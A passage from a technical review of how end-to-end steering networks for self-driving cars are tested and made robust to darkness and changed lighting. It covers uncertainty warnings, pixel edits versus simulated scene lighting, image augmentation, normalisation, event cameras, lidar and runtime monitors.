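The bound works for any success rate, so it is cautious. For the 25 trips that Codevilla's team used per test, it guarantees an error of no more than 27 percentage points, though the actual error would usually be much smaller. Its advantage is that a tester can calculate the number before starting and then split the trips among several computers.

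The drives also have to be independent. If every drive starts the same way and the network always gives the same output for the same input, 738 drives contain no more information than one. The tester has to vary something at random, such as the starting position, and the estimate then applies to that range of variation.

An estimate across all weathers needs 738 drives in total, but it can hide a failure in one type of weather, as the dropout network's average would if nobody had separated the results in rain. The five-part experiment above would need 738 drives for each part, or 3,690 altogether. At 20 seconds per drive, that is about 20 hours of simulated driving, which seems a modest amount for isolating the sun's effect.

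### Can a network give warning before it crashes?

Driving in poor light would be less dangerous if the car could detect that its steering had become unreliable and slow down. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) looked for a way to detect this in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*. They used the Udacity simulator and did not vary the light, but the 2019 CARLA study built on their method.

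The researchers trained and tested two PilotNet variants with dropout on 24,496 images, using a fifth of them only for testing. One variant output a steering angle, and the other sorted the angle into one of 200 classes, each a quarter of a degree wide. During driving, the software ran each camera image through the network 128 times with dropout on, so the outputs could differ.

For the first variant, the researchers measured uncertainty by the variance of the outputs. For the second, the most useful measure was mutual information. Each pass $t$ assigns a probability to every steering class, written together as $p_t$. With $T$ passes,

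$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c).$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. The formula is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

Suppose there are two classes, left and right. If every pass gives each class 50%, both terms are 0.69 and the mutual information is 0. If half the passes give left 100% and the other half give right 100%, the average is still 50:50, so the first term is still 0.69. But each pass puts 100% on one class, so the second term is 0 and the mutual information is 0.69. A high value therefore means the passes' predictions contradict one another.

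In the first of two checks, Michelmore and colleagues drew the steering direction on 200 test images as a straight line covering about three seconds of travel, and marked an image as unsafe if the line left the road. Given one unsafe and one safe image, mutual information was higher for the unsafe one 77% of the time. Variance was higher for the unsafe one 64% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The two measures came from different networks, so the difference may not be due to the measures alone.

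The second check used actual crashes in the simulator. In the first five crashes, mutual information peaked between 1.17 and 5.17 seconds before impact. A threshold set for three seconds ahead caught 73% of the moments that led to a crash but also flagged 28% of normal moments.

That false-alarm rate would be a serious nuisance on a road, and a driver would soon ignore the alarm. If one moment in 100 came three seconds before a crash, which would already be terrible driving, the threshold would correctly flag about 7 out of 1,000 moments and wrongly flag about 277. Roughly one alarm in 39 would be real.

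The 2019 study tested the idea in CARLA with a parked car 40 metres ahead. An obstacle suits this kind of signal because swerving left and swerving right can both be correct. Training on squared error pushes a network with a single output towards the average of the two, which is straight into the parked car. A Bayesian neural network can show the conflict because some sets of weights produce steering to the left and others to the right.

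Michelmore and colleagues combined mutual information with what they called decision confidence, the share of sampled networks whose steering is close to the chosen command. When confidence fell below 0.7, the car slowed down and alerted the operator, and below 0.6 it braked and signaled the operator to take over. If confidence was at least 0.7 but mutual information exceeded 0.45, the car only slowed down.

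In unfamiliar conditions, the variational network never completed the test safely without these rules, but it was safe 90% of the time with them. In the familiar version of the test, the car stayed safe on every drive and never stopped to ask for help, so the rules did not simply make it stop everywhere.

Decision confidence is also estimated from random samples, so the bound on the number of drives applies to it too. With the 128 passes per image used in the 2018 study, the bound guarantees an error of no more than 0.12 at 95% confidence. The thresholds for slowing and braking are only 0.1 apart, so sampling error could sometimes determine whether the car slows or brakes.

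The obstacle test kept the weather fixed, so it doesn't show whether the same warning would work in bad light. It may not, because only the last layers of the 2019 networks varied between samples. If the fixed convolutional layers fail to detect a lane line in the dark, every sampled network gets the same faulty features, and they may all output the same wrong command. Mutual information would then stay low while the car left its lane. The rainy roundabout would be a good place to check, because the dropout network often failed there. If mutual information did not rise before those failures, it would be hard to trust as a warning at dusk.

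## Is darkening the picture the same test as darkening the scene?

Lowering the sun in the CARLA driving simulator darkens the scene, but it can also change the shadows, the street lamps and the camera's exposure. Many testers instead darken the finished image, which is quicker and works in any simulator. Others use a generative neural network to repaint each frame as a night scene. A steering network can pass one of these tests and fail another, because the dark images differ in more than brightness.

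### Three ways to make a street dark

Suppose a tester takes camera images from a car driving down a street at noon and multiplies every pixel value by 0.1. The result looks like a badly underexposed photograph of noon. Each parked car still has a short shadow beneath it, and the street lamps and headlights are off. The sky darkens by the same factor as the road, whereas at dusk the sky usually stays much brighter than the road. The experiment is well controlled, however, because the road and the traffic stay exactly where they were, so only the pixel values can have changed the steering.

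The edited image also has less noise than a real image of a dark scene. A camera sensor counts photons, and the count in each pixel varies at random by roughly its square root. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has noise of about 100, or 1%. Multiplying the pixel value by 0.01 shrinks the signal and the noise together, so the noise is still 1%. If the light on the street falls to a hundredth of its level and the exposure stays the same, the pixel collects 100 photons, with noise of about 10, or 10%. Testers can add this noise, called Poisson noise, as a second edit. Lambertenghi and colleagues included it in their 2025 benchmark but tested each edit separately.

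When the scene's lighting changes, the simulator draws the whole image again, so shadows and reflections can change too. Their realism depends on what the simulator's builders modelled. In the Udacity simulator, Lambertenghi's team created new conditions by changing the strength of the light and the skybox, the picture of the sky that surrounds the virtual world. Neither change adds headlights. The team also noted that simulators cannot fully reproduce the noise of a particular real sensor.

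A generative model can add lit windows and headlights because it has learned from photographs what night looks like. But it does not calculate where the light goes, so the headlights it adds may not light up the road ahead.

Physics-based relighting is meant to fix this. *Sun Off, Lights On* (2024) builds a three-dimensional model of the street from one daytime photograph, removes the sun, switches on some of the light sources and traces light rays through the scene. *NPSim* (2025) uses a similar approach but leaves out the motion blur that long exposures cause at night. Both were designed for networks that label the parts of an image, not for steering networks.

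| | Pixel perturbation | Scene lighting change | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadows | stay where they were | move if the simulator calculates them | can change, but may not match the light |
| Headlights and lamps | get darker or brighter with everything else | light the road if the scene includes them | can appear, but may not light the road |
| Exposure | same as in the original image | depends on the simulated camera | resembles that of the training photographs |
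| Sensor noise | shrinks or grows with the pixel values | missing unless the simulator adds it | may resemble noise, but does not follow the sensor's physics |
| Severity | a number in a formula, usually at five levels | sun angle, light strength or a named condition | a text prompt and guidance settings |

### Repainting the frame as night

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, repainted the Udacity simulator's images with diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step. They compared three methods:

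- Instruction editing changes the whole image according to a written instruction.
- Inpainting repaints everything except the road, whose pixels it copies from the original.
- Inpainting with refinement then reworks the whole image, guided by a map of the original's edges.

Both inpainting methods have a drawback for lighting tests. Plain inpainting puts a daylight road under a night sky. Refinement can darken the road, but the edge map helps preserve the lane edges, and losing those edges is one of the main ways darkness could cause a steering error.

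None of the three methods has a setting for how dark the night should be. The tester writes a prompt and chooses a guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt shapes the image. If the scale is too high, the model can change the road itself.

To estimate how unfamiliar the new images were, the team trained another network to reconstruct the steering networks' training images, then measured its error on the repainted ones. For night, dust storm and forest, the three conditions furthest from the training data, the error was 0.218 with instruction editing and about 0.08 with either inpainting method, so the severity of "night" depends heavily on the method used to create it.

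The number of failures varied just as widely. In those three conditions, Baresi and colleagues' DAVE-2 network left the lane or hit something 74 times with instruction editing, 10 times with inpainting and 4 times with refinement, compared with 7 times under the simulator's own light and weather settings. The team pooled the three conditions, so the counts don't show how many failures happened at night. People rated the instruction-edited images as the least realistic, and the team suggested that this may have misled the networks. Some of the 74 failures may therefore be reactions to unrealistic images rather than to darkness.

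An automatic check discarded any image in which the road had changed shape, including about 48% of the instruction-edited ones. It did not test whether the lighting was plausible.

The diffusion models took between 0.9 and 2.2 seconds per image, and consecutive frames could look quite different. To solve both problems, the team trained smaller networks to imitate the diffusion models' output, which cut the time to 12.3 milliseconds. Each handled one condition and one method, so nine conditions and three methods required 27 networks. Lambertenghi's team left generative methods out of the 2025 benchmark partly because such a network works only on images like those it was trained on. A tester who switched to another simulator would probably have to retrain all 27.

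### Editing pixels in two simulators

The 2025 benchmark tested DAVE-2 with both pixel perturbations and scene lighting changes. Its version of the network has eight layers, controls the throttle as well as the steering, and learned to drive in the right-hand lane as fast as possible.

For the pixel tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues trained one copy of the network in the Udacity simulator and another in Donkey Car, using recordings of a human driving on randomly generated roads. They tested each copy on ten hand-designed roads, ranging from straight to very winding. Both copies finished all ten under normal conditions.

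The team spaced its five severity levels evenly, with the highest producing an image that people could only just interpret. It tested each edit on ten roads at all five levels, for 50 drives in each simulator. A drive failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds.

Most edits took under 10 milliseconds on an Apple M1 processor with images of 240 by 320 pixels, well within the limit of 33.3 milliseconds per frame. The limit did not account for the time the steering network needs, but this probably made little difference, since Baresi's team measured 1.2 milliseconds for their DAVE-2 on a faster computer.

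In the results below, jitter is the rate at which the car's distance from the lane centre changes, relative to the lane width. Jitter and time are averages over successful drives only.

| Simulator and edit | Success rate | Left the lane | Ran out of time | Jitter | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Udacity, no edit | 100% | 0 | 0 | 2.83% | 97 s |
| Udacity, brightness | 92% | 3 | 1 | 12.2% | 123 s |
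| Udacity, contrast | 90% | 4 | 1 | 16.4% | 93 s |
| Donkey Car, no edit | 100% | 0 | 0 | 2.50% | 102 s |
| Donkey Car, brightness | 96% | 2 | 0 | 10.4% | 95 s |
| Donkey Car, contrast | 52% | 17 | 7 | 13.8% | 92 s |

The brightness edit caused few failures, but jitter in the successful drives was about four times as high as without the edit. A tester who looked only at the success rate would miss most of this effect.

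The team described the brightness edit as a change in intensity, without saying whether it made images brighter or darker, so the 92% and 96% are not results for darkness specifically. They described the contrast edit as increasing the differences in brightness within an image, which is closer to harsh sunlight than to an overcast evening.

Contrast is also the lighting edit whose effect differed most clearly between the two simulators. It did much more harm in Donkey Car, although most edits did more harm in Udacity. The team attributed the general pattern to how the simulators move the car. Udacity models wheel friction, while Donkey Car calculates the new position directly from the commands. This doesn't explain the contrast result. The two copies of DAVE-2 were trained on different graphics, so they may rely on different edges or shades. Also, in seven of the 24 contrast failures in Donkey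 Car, the car ran out of time, which may reflect a throttle problem more than a steering one.

The success rates are averages over all five levels, so they don't show whether mild edits caused any failures. The benchmark's published figures for the spread between levels give some indication. The team labelled these figures standard deviations, but the one for contrast in Donkey Car is 197, and the standard deviation of five percentages can't exceed about 55. The figures match ten times the variance in the number of roads completed at each level.

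If this reading is right, the four brightness failures in Udacity must have occurred at three levels, with two at one level and one at each of the others. At least one therefore happened at level 3 or below, where people could still read the image fairly easily. In Donkey Car, both brightness failures occurred at the same level. Contrast failures there were concentrated at the two worst levels, where at least 17 of 20 drives failed, and one or two other levels had no failures.

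Sensitivity to light also depends on the network. The team applied the same edits to SegFormer, a network that labels each pixel as road, car, tree and so on. They scored it by the overlap between its labelled areas and the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. SegFormer averaged 0.66 on unaltered images and never fell below 0.65 with the brightness or contrast edits. It scored 0.67 to 0.69 on rendered versions of the same street in morning, overcast and sunset light. Neither the pixel edits nor the scene lighting changes did much harm, so the two tests led to the same conclusion for SegFormer.

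### Darkening the scene in Udacity

Darkening the picture and darkening the scene led to different conclusions for DAVE-2. The team trained another copy of the network in the Udacity simulator, this time on the driving of a conventional controller that follows points along the road. They tested it on 15 new roads, chosen so that it would finish only ten under normal conditions.

The success rate fell from 64% under nominal conditions to 57% at dawn and 21% in the still darker "moonshine" condition. It was also 21% in "starry", the darkest of the four.

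The paper gives a success rate of 5% for a fourth condition, "dark/overcast", which was the darkest of all. This is almost certainly a mistake, because even a single success on 14 or 15 roads would give about 7%. The other percentages match the numbers of failures if the team counted 14 roads. For example, five failures leave nine successes, and 9 out of 14 is 64%. The team listed seven failures in the dark/overcast condition, which would make the success rate 50%.

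If the count of seven failures is correct, the network did better in the darkest condition than under the moon or stars. In that case, the appearance of the sky may have mattered as well as the amount of light.

The two experiments used different roads and training data, so the success rates themselves are not comparable. Only the drops from each baseline are, and even those only roughly:

| Change in Udacity | Baseline | With the change | Drop |
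|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel brightness, average of five levels | 100% | 92% | 8 points |
| Dawn | 64% | 57% | 7 points |
| Moonshine | 64% | 21% | 43 points |
| Starry | 64% | 21% | 43 points |

The drop at dawn is one road out of 14, so it could easily be chance. The drops under the moon and stars are six roads each, which is harder to attribute to chance. But the scene tests used roads that were already difficult for the network, and a small steering error is more likely to end a drive on a tight bend than on a straight road. The pixel figure also averages mild and severe edits, while each scene condition has one fixed strength. The results therefore suggest that a dim scene can do much more harm than an average pixel edit, but they don't show that it would at the same brightness and on the same roads.

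The brightness edit also seems to have made the driving unsteady, while the dim scenes seem to have slowed it down. With the edit, jitter rose from 2.83% to 12.2%. Under the moon and stars, it rose only from 2.32% to about 2.7%, but successful drives took 98 seconds on average instead of 28. However, the figures for the dim scenes come from only three successful roads each, and a slower car also drifts sideways more slowly, which keeps the jitter low.

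### Fine-tuning on edited images

Lambertenghi and colleagues then tried to make the network more robust by fine-tuning it on pixel perturbations. They let it drive on two new random roads while they applied each edit at all five levels. The conventional controller ran in "shadow mode", calculating the correct commands without controlling the car. It uses the car's position, not the image, so its commands stayed correct however much the edit altered the picture. The team fine-tuned the network with a single pass through this data, then repeated the scene lighting tests.

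| Light | Failures before | Failures after | Success before | Success after | Jitter before | Jitter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 5 | 3 | 64% | 78% | 2.32% | 5.20% |
| Dawn | 6 | 5 | 57% | 64% | 2.56% | 4.47% |
| Moonshine | 11 | 3 | 21% | 78% | 2.68% | 3.98% |
| Starry | 11 | 3 | 21% | 78% | 2.78% | 3.29% |
| Dark/overcast | 7 | 2 | unclear | 85% | 2.66% | 3.33% |

After being fine-tuned only on edited images, the network finished as many roads under the moon and stars as in nominal light. This is good evidence that pixel edits and scene lighting have something in common. The paper reports a gain of up to 80 percentage points in the dark/overcast condition, but this depends on the doubtful 5% figure. The largest reliable gain is 57 points, under the moon and stars.

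It is harder to tell which part of the training helped. The image edits included noise, blur and false colours as well as brightness and contrast. The training also covered two extra roads and the correct responses to the network's own mistakes, which probably helps in any light. The network's success rate in nominal light rose by 14 points, so at least part of the improvement had nothing to do with darkness. A second network, fine-tuned on the same two roads without the image edits, would have helped separate these effects.

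The fine-tuned network also drove less steadily in every light. Jitter rose most under nominal conditions, where it more than doubled. Faster driving might explain part of the rise under the moon and stars, where successful drives took about 26 seconds instead of 98. It can't explain the rise in nominal light, where the average time went up from 28 to 35 seconds. The extra successes may have come on more difficult roads, which would raise both jitter and average time. The team concluded that future work should weigh robustness against smooth driving.

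### Searching for bad combinations of road and image

Testing every perturbation at every severity level on every possible road would take far too long. The 2026 version of PerturbationDrive, the software behind the benchmark, can search for combinations that are likely to cause problems. Leonhard and colleagues describe each test by four numbers: the number of turns in the road, its average curvature, the type of perturbation and its severity.

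The evolutionary search starts with a varied set of tests, runs them in the simulator and scores the results. It then keeps the most promising tests, combines and slightly changes them, and runs the new ones. By default it works with 75 tests at a time for 50 generations, and each simulated drive lasts 30 seconds. The team put the maximum at 7,500 drives, or about 62 hours of simulated driving.

The score depends on the average and largest cross-track errors, the time until a failure and whether the drive failed. The search favours large errors and long times before a failure, so a car that drifts slowly out of its lane can score better than one that crashes at the first bend.

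This kind of search needs the perturbation types in a meaningful order, so that a small change to a type's number leads to a similar type. The team ranked 49 perturbations by how much they degraded DAVE-2's driving on ten roads at five levels, a total of 2,450 scenarios. This ranking may not suit lighting well. In the 2025 benchmark, contrast was among the most harmful edits in Donkey Car but one of the milder ones in Udacity, so no single rank would be right for both. Brightness would probably rank as mild, so a search for large errors may spend little time on it.

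For light, the software's simpler "greedy" mode may be more useful. It starts each perturbation at the lowest level and increases it until the car fails, which shows how small a change in brightness is enough to cause a failure on a given road.

The new version also includes less uniform changes of light. It can overlay a video of glare on the camera images at five levels, from 80% transparent to fully visible. It can also find the pixels that most influence the network's output and change the brightness of only those pixels. A tester could use this to darken a lane line but not the rest of the road, a little like a patch of shadow. However, the position of a real shadow depends on the sun and the trees, not on which pixels most influence the network.

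Leonhard and colleagues reported no lighting results in their description of the software. Lambertenghi and colleagues have since used its perturbations on the Passat. The 2026 version also works with CARLA, where a tester could run a fairer comparison than the one in Udacity. The same network would drive the same roads twice, once with a lower sun and once with a pixel edit that gives the image the same average brightness.

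## What makes a steering network less sensitive to light?

Fine-tuning on edited images helped a DAVE-2 network drive under a simulated night sky, although its steering became less steady. Engineers can also record training data in more kinds of light, rescale the image before the network receives it, or switch to another sensor. If the network still can't handle the lighting, a separate monitor can raise an alarm.

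### Training on more kinds of light

The most direct remedy is to record training data in all the lighting the car will drive in, but on real roads this means driving by day, at dusk and at night. Zadok, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Explorations and Lessons Learned in Building an Autonomous Formula SAE Car*, instead trained a modified PilotNet entirely in simulation and then ran it on a real student racing car. Their simulator could run through a whole day's sunlight in a few minutes while somebody drove, and about 77% of the training data was recorded this way. They also varied the clouds and the sunlight, and added copies of images with the brightness changed by up to 40%.

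The team said training under a moving sun made the network very robust to shadows and to the difference between day and night. However, they published no comparison with a network trained under a fixed sun, and most of the real-world tests took place around noon. The biggest improvement they measured came from shifted camera views, which increased the time the simulated car stayed on the track from 6 minutes to 3 hours.

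There is better evidence for editing the training images. Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues (2022), in *AutoJoin*, compared several ways of doing this on recorded images, using NVIDIA's network design among others. Their own method, also called AutoJoin, changes a brightness or colour value $v$ to

$$v' = (1-\alpha)\,v + \alpha\,t,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit and $t$ is the value it moves towards, usually 0 for darker and 255 for lighter. At $\alpha = 0.5$, paint at 200 and asphalt at 80 become 100 and 40 in the darker version and about 228 and 168 in the lighter one. The difference halves both times. The lighter version therefore looks more like haze than like an overexposed photograph, and it never clips at intermediate strengths, so it does little to prepare a network for glare.

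AutoJoin starts training on unedited images. After each pass through the data in which the error falls, it raises the maximum strength of the image edits by a tenth of the allowed range. These edits include noise, blur and distortion. AutoJoin also adds a decoder, a second set of layers trained to rebuild the original image from the network's features, and removes it after training.

Two of the rival methods look for harmful edits. MaxUp makes several edited copies of each image and trains on the one that causes the largest error. The method by Shen and colleagues tests the network on whole sets of edited images before each round of training and adds to the training data the sets on which the network does worst, so that training concentrates on edits the network can't yet handle.

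The table gives the mean absolute steering error on one of the datasets (lower is better):

| Training method | Unedited images | One edit | Several edits at once | Edits absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited images only | 3.35 | 11.33 | 25.03 | 10.94 |
| MaxUp | 4.40 | 5.01 | 12.21 | 6.71 |
| Shen and colleagues | 3.08 | 3.76 | 16.27 | 6.01 |
| AutoJoin without the decoder | 3.09 | 3.81 | 11.90 | 5.33 |
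| AutoJoin | 2.86 | 3.53 | 11.21 | 5.12 |

AutoJoin does nearly as well without its decoder, so most of its gain came from the edited images. MaxUp made the network worse on unedited images in one dataset but made almost no difference on those in a second. Shen's method was much slower than AutoJoin, partly because it adds nine edited copies of the dataset to the original. In a speed test with the larger ResNet-50 network, one pass took 785 seconds with Shen's method and 131 with AutoJoin.

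These figures don't isolate the effect of brightness. The "one edit" column averages 75 combinations of edit and strength, of which only ten change brightness directly. When Villarreal and colleagues removed the brightness, hue and saturation edits from training, the error with several edits at once rose from 11.21 to 18.05, so training on at least one of those three matters a lot.

Newer networks that plan a path have also gained from robust training, but the gain in poor light can be small. In *RoCA* (2025), robust training reduced the average path error in low light from 0.577 to 0.564 metres. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that path error fell by an average of 0.15 across six types of image corruption, including changes in contrast.

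### When an edit erases the road

A strong enough edit removes the information the network needs. A gain of 3.2 turns both the paint and the asphalt white, and a shift of −200 turns both black. Suppose the training set contains a left-hand bend labelled −0.02 and a right-hand bend labelled +0.02, and the program turns both images completely black. Training then pushes the network towards 0, the average of the two labels, so it learns to drive straight on in both bends.

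Searching for harmful edits can make this problem worse, because an image without a visible road usually causes a large error. The search will keep choosing such images unless the tester limits the range of edits. Villarreal's team set the darkest brightness to 10 instead of 0 to avoid completely black images. This minimum alone doesn't keep the lane line visible, because at $\alpha = 1$ every pixel would have a brightness of 10.

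In *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues (2023) avoided editing images, partly because networks can learn to recognise the edit instead of the road, as NVIDIA's did with its warped images. A brightness edit carries less of that risk because it leaves the steering label unchanged.

### A recipe with published ranges

These steps combine settings from several studies. Nobody has tested them as a set.

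1. Record in every kind of light the car will meet. Sevinc and colleagues used up to about one night image for every four day images, which recovered only part of the loss at night, so treat one in five as a minimum.
2. Multiply brightness and contrast by separate random factors between 0.8 and 1.2. Sevinc's team used a strength of 0.2 for both, which in common image software gives this range, on a fifth of the training images.
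3. If the network still steers well on unedited images, widen the brightness range gradually to 0.6–1.4, the probable meaning of Zadok's "up to 40%".
4. Add gamma changes between about 0.7 and 1.4. This range is a conversion, not a published setting: for asphalt at 80, it produces about the same values as gains of 1.4 and 0.6.
5. Add artificial shadows, since a uniform edit can't imitate them. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, edited 60% of their training data with a mix of flips, shifts, shadows and brightness changes.
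6. Look at the strongest edits before training, and reduce any that hide the lane edges. Afterwards, check the driving in normal light as well as in the dark.

This recipe may help with clouds, exposure errors and light shade, but it won't replace night recordings. Sevinc's night images were on average less than a tenth as bright as the day images, much darker than a gain of 0.6 would produce. The team's network trained only on day images failed at night, even though its training included step 2.

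### Cancelling brightness before the first layer

Per-image normalisation tries to remove the change in brightness so that the network doesn't have to learn it. For every image, the software calculates the mean pixel value $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, then replaces each value $x$ with

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

If a paint pixel has a value of 200 and an asphalt pixel has a value of 80, their mean is 140 and their standard deviation is 60. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns them into +1 and −1. At half brightness, the pixels are 100 and 40, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 30, so they again become +1 and −1.

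The same happens for any positive gain $c$ and shift $b$, as long as nothing clips. The mean becomes $c\mu + b$, the standard deviation becomes $c\sigma$, and

$$z' = \frac{(cx + b) - (c\mu + b)}{c\sigma} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} = z.$$

A shadow affects only part of the image, so normalising the whole image with a single mean and standard deviation cannot cancel it. In a four-pixel image with paint (200) and asphalt (80) on each side, a shadow that multiplies the right-hand pair by 0.4 gives values of 200, 80, 80 and 32. After normalisation they are 1.64, −0.29, −0.29 and −1.06. Shaded paint still has the same value as sunlit asphalt. The sunlit asphalt has also changed from −1 to −0.29, although the light on it stayed the same. A bright headlight can alter the rest of the image in a similar way.

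Normalisation can't undo clipping either. If we add a third pixel, pale concrete at 140, to the original two, a gain of 2 clips both the paint and the concrete to 255, and normalisation then gives both a value of 0.71. The third pixel is needed to show this because normalising any two different values always gives +1 and −1.

Normalizing each image cannot restore a good signal from a dark scene, because it amplifies the sensor noise along with the signal. In a nearly featureless image, dividing by a small standard deviation can turn faint noise into strong edges.

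Histogram equalisation replaces each pixel's value with 255 times the share of pixels that are equally dark or darker, so the result depends only on the pixel's rank. If asphalt at 80, concrete at 140 and paint at 200 each cover a third of the image, they become 85, 170 and 255. A gamma of 2 changes the original values to about 25, 77 and 157 but keeps their order, so equalisation gives the same result. Per-image normalisation cancels gains and shifts but not gamma changes. Equalisation can cancel all three until clipping or rounding makes different pixels equal.

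The main drawback of equalisation is that it can exaggerate small differences. If most of the image is nearly uniform asphalt, equalisation spreads those similar greys over much of the brightness range, which makes cracks and sensor noise more visible. Local versions equalise each part of the image separately, which can bring out a lane line in the shade but may also change the contrast between neighbouring areas. The case for per-image normalisation and equalisation is based on how they change pixel values, and driving tests are needed to show whether the benefit outweighs the extra noise.

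Batch normalisation uses stored averages instead of each image's own. University of Tartu tests by Tampuu and colleagues give some evidence that it doesn't remove a network's sensitivity to light. Their modified PilotNet had batch normalisation in seven of its nine layers and was trained only on daytime driving. At night, with dipped headlights, the camera versions steered off the road immediately.

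A software fault had also swapped the red and blue channels in that test. In an appendix to the 2022 version of the paper, Tampuu and colleagues report the same fault during daytime driving, when these networks drove roughly 670 to 1,190 metres between interventions. The fault made them worse, but it doesn't explain why they failed immediately in the dark.

A generative network can also translate an unfamiliar image into familiar conditions. In *Visual-based Autonomous Driving Deployment from a Stochastic and Uncertainty-aware Perspective* (2019), Tai, Yun and colleagues trained a driving network in three CARLA weather conditions and tested it in heavy daytime rain. Their software turned each rainy image into several versions that resembled the training weather. For each version, the driving network produced a command and an estimate of its uncertainty, and the car followed the command with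 the lowest uncertainty.

The team reported better driving than with earlier methods. However, the translator had to learn from images of the rainy test condition, so it helps with conditions engineers have already recorded. It can also alter the road in the image, and the most certain command may then fit the altered road instead of the real one.

### Event cameras

An ordinary camera measures how bright each pixel is. An event camera reports when a pixel's brightness changes by a certain proportion. In an idealised model, each pixel sends an event when the logarithm of its brightness has changed by a fixed amount. A constant gain $c$ cancels out, because

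$$\log(cx_2) - \log(cx_1) = \log x_2 - \log x_1.$$

Sevinc's team tested the idea in December 2025 with a sensor that records events and ordinary greyscale images at the same time. They added up the events over every 50 milliseconds to make an image, and selected about 130,000 matching pairs by day and as many by night. They trained the same type of network on each kind of image, using training sets of mostly day or mostly night images with a minority of the other. The average pixel value of the event images was only 7% lower at night than by day.

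The errors below are root mean squared errors in the steering-wheel angle:

| Tested | Trained mostly | Event camera | Grey camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| By day | by day | 11.6° | 16.5° |
| By day | by night | 17.3° | 19.2° |
| By night | by night | 8.1° | 12.6° |
| By night | by day | 11.8° | 18.1° |

The event camera did better in every row. Even when trained mostly by day, it steered more accurately at night than the grey camera trained mostly by night. But it was still sensitive to the mismatch. Training in the wrong light raised its error by 49% in the day test and 46% in the night test, compared with 16% and 44% for the grey camera. Its advantage comes mainly from its lower error when the training and test light match.

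The event camera also failed at night when the network was trained only on daytime images. Its error was 20.8°, close to the grey camera's 21.4°, and its predictions explained just 2.6% of the variance in steering. So the similar averages by day and night don't mean that the images are equivalent to a network, and training with an event camera still requires recordings from both day and night.

The results are probably somewhat optimistic. For each network, the team chose the training stage that scored best on the test images, and none of the networks drove a car. An event camera also outputs very little when both the car and its surroundings are still. The study doesn't cover this case, because the team removed recordings made below 15 km/h.

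### Steering by lidar images

Lidar avoids some of the problem by supplying its own light. The sensor that Tampuu's team mounted on a Lexus sends out infrared laser pulses and produces an image with three channels:

- depth, the distance to each surface
- intensity, the strength of the returning pulse
- ambient radiation, the infrared light already present in the scene

The team trained PilotNet variants with the same layers on either lidar images or ordinary camera images, all recorded by day on Estonian rally roads. They then drove a 4.3-kilometre track in both directions at 80% of a human driver's speed. The network controlled only the steering. The table gives the distance covered per intervention:

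| Networks and conditions | Metres per intervention |
|---|---|
| Three camera networks, spring day | 4,232; 2,091; 1,199 |
| Three lidar networks, autumn day | 4,221; 4,233; 2,811 |
| One lidar network, two autumn night drives | 1,027; 2,792 |
| Three lidar networks, winter with snow | 425; 364; 226 |
| Three lidar networks, spring day, after the sensor had moved | 436; 481; 252 |

The lidar networks could drive at night without training on any night recordings. Tampuu's team called the loss in performance minimal, which seems generous. The lidar network in the night rows needed two interventions over two daytime drives and eleven over two night drives of similar length. These counts are small, and results varied between sessions, but they don't rule out an effect of darkness.

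The intensity channel seems to have contributed most to the driving performance. A network that used only intensity needed two interventions on the whole route. One that used only depth needed 22 in under 1.7 kilometres, and one that used only ambient radiation needed 19 in 330 metres. The ambient channel depends on sunlight, so it has much the same weakness as a camera.

Lidar input has its own distribution shifts. In snow, the networks drove reasonably well through forest but left the road between open fields. Moving the sensor on the car before the spring session made them drive much worse, and did more harm than nightfall, even though the team tried to adjust the images.

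### Warning signs while driving

A runtime monitor is meant to detect trouble early enough for the car or the driver to act, but it doesn't improve the steering. One option is to estimate the network's uncertainty, as in the CARLA experiments. SelfOracle, by Stocco and Calzana, instead checks whether the camera image looks unfamiliar.

Like Baresi's check on repainted images, the monitor uses an autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild familiar images, and treats a large error as a warning. It calculates the mean squared difference between the pixels of the original and rebuilt images, then averages it over several frames so that a single odd frame doesn't set off an alarm. The team chose the threshold by fitting a statistical curve to the errors from normal driving and picking the value that only 5% or 1% of them should exceed. *DeepGuard* (2021) describes another monitor based on the same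 kind of error.

Stocco's team tested SelfOracle on recordings from the Udacity simulator, where a DAVE-2 network and two others drove through a day–night cycle, rain, snow and fog. The monitor had to raise an alarm within a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The results for DAVE-2, with one of the best autoencoders, were:

| Threshold | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms in unfamiliar conditions | False alarms in normal conditions |
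|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 149 of 196 | 47 | 13.4% of windows | 4.2% of windows |
| 1% | 107 of 196 | 89 | 5.8% of windows | 0.3% of windows |

Across all three networks, the 5% threshold caught 77% of failures. The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1% alongside this figure, but its detailed results give 4.6% in normal conditions at that threshold. For DAVE-2, the rate was 4.2% of three-second windows, or roughly one false alarm every 70 seconds of normal driving. The stricter threshold reduces this to about one every 17 minutes but misses almost half the failures.

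Many alarms in unfamiliar conditions are false because an unfamiliar image doesn't always lead to bad steering. A network that has learned to cope with dusk may drive well while the monitor keeps raising alarms. The monitor could also miss bad steering in the dark, since its reconstruction error depends on pixel values. If an autoencoder rebuilt an image at half brightness with the same relative error, the squared error would fall to a quarter, and the darker image would look more familiar. The team did not report results for the day–night cycle separately, so it's unclear how well SelfOracle detects darkness alone.

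The warning times may also be too optimistic. Detection was hardly worse six seconds before a failure, but Stocco's team noted that their simulated conditions changed gradually. A tunnel entrance can change the light in a fraction of a second.

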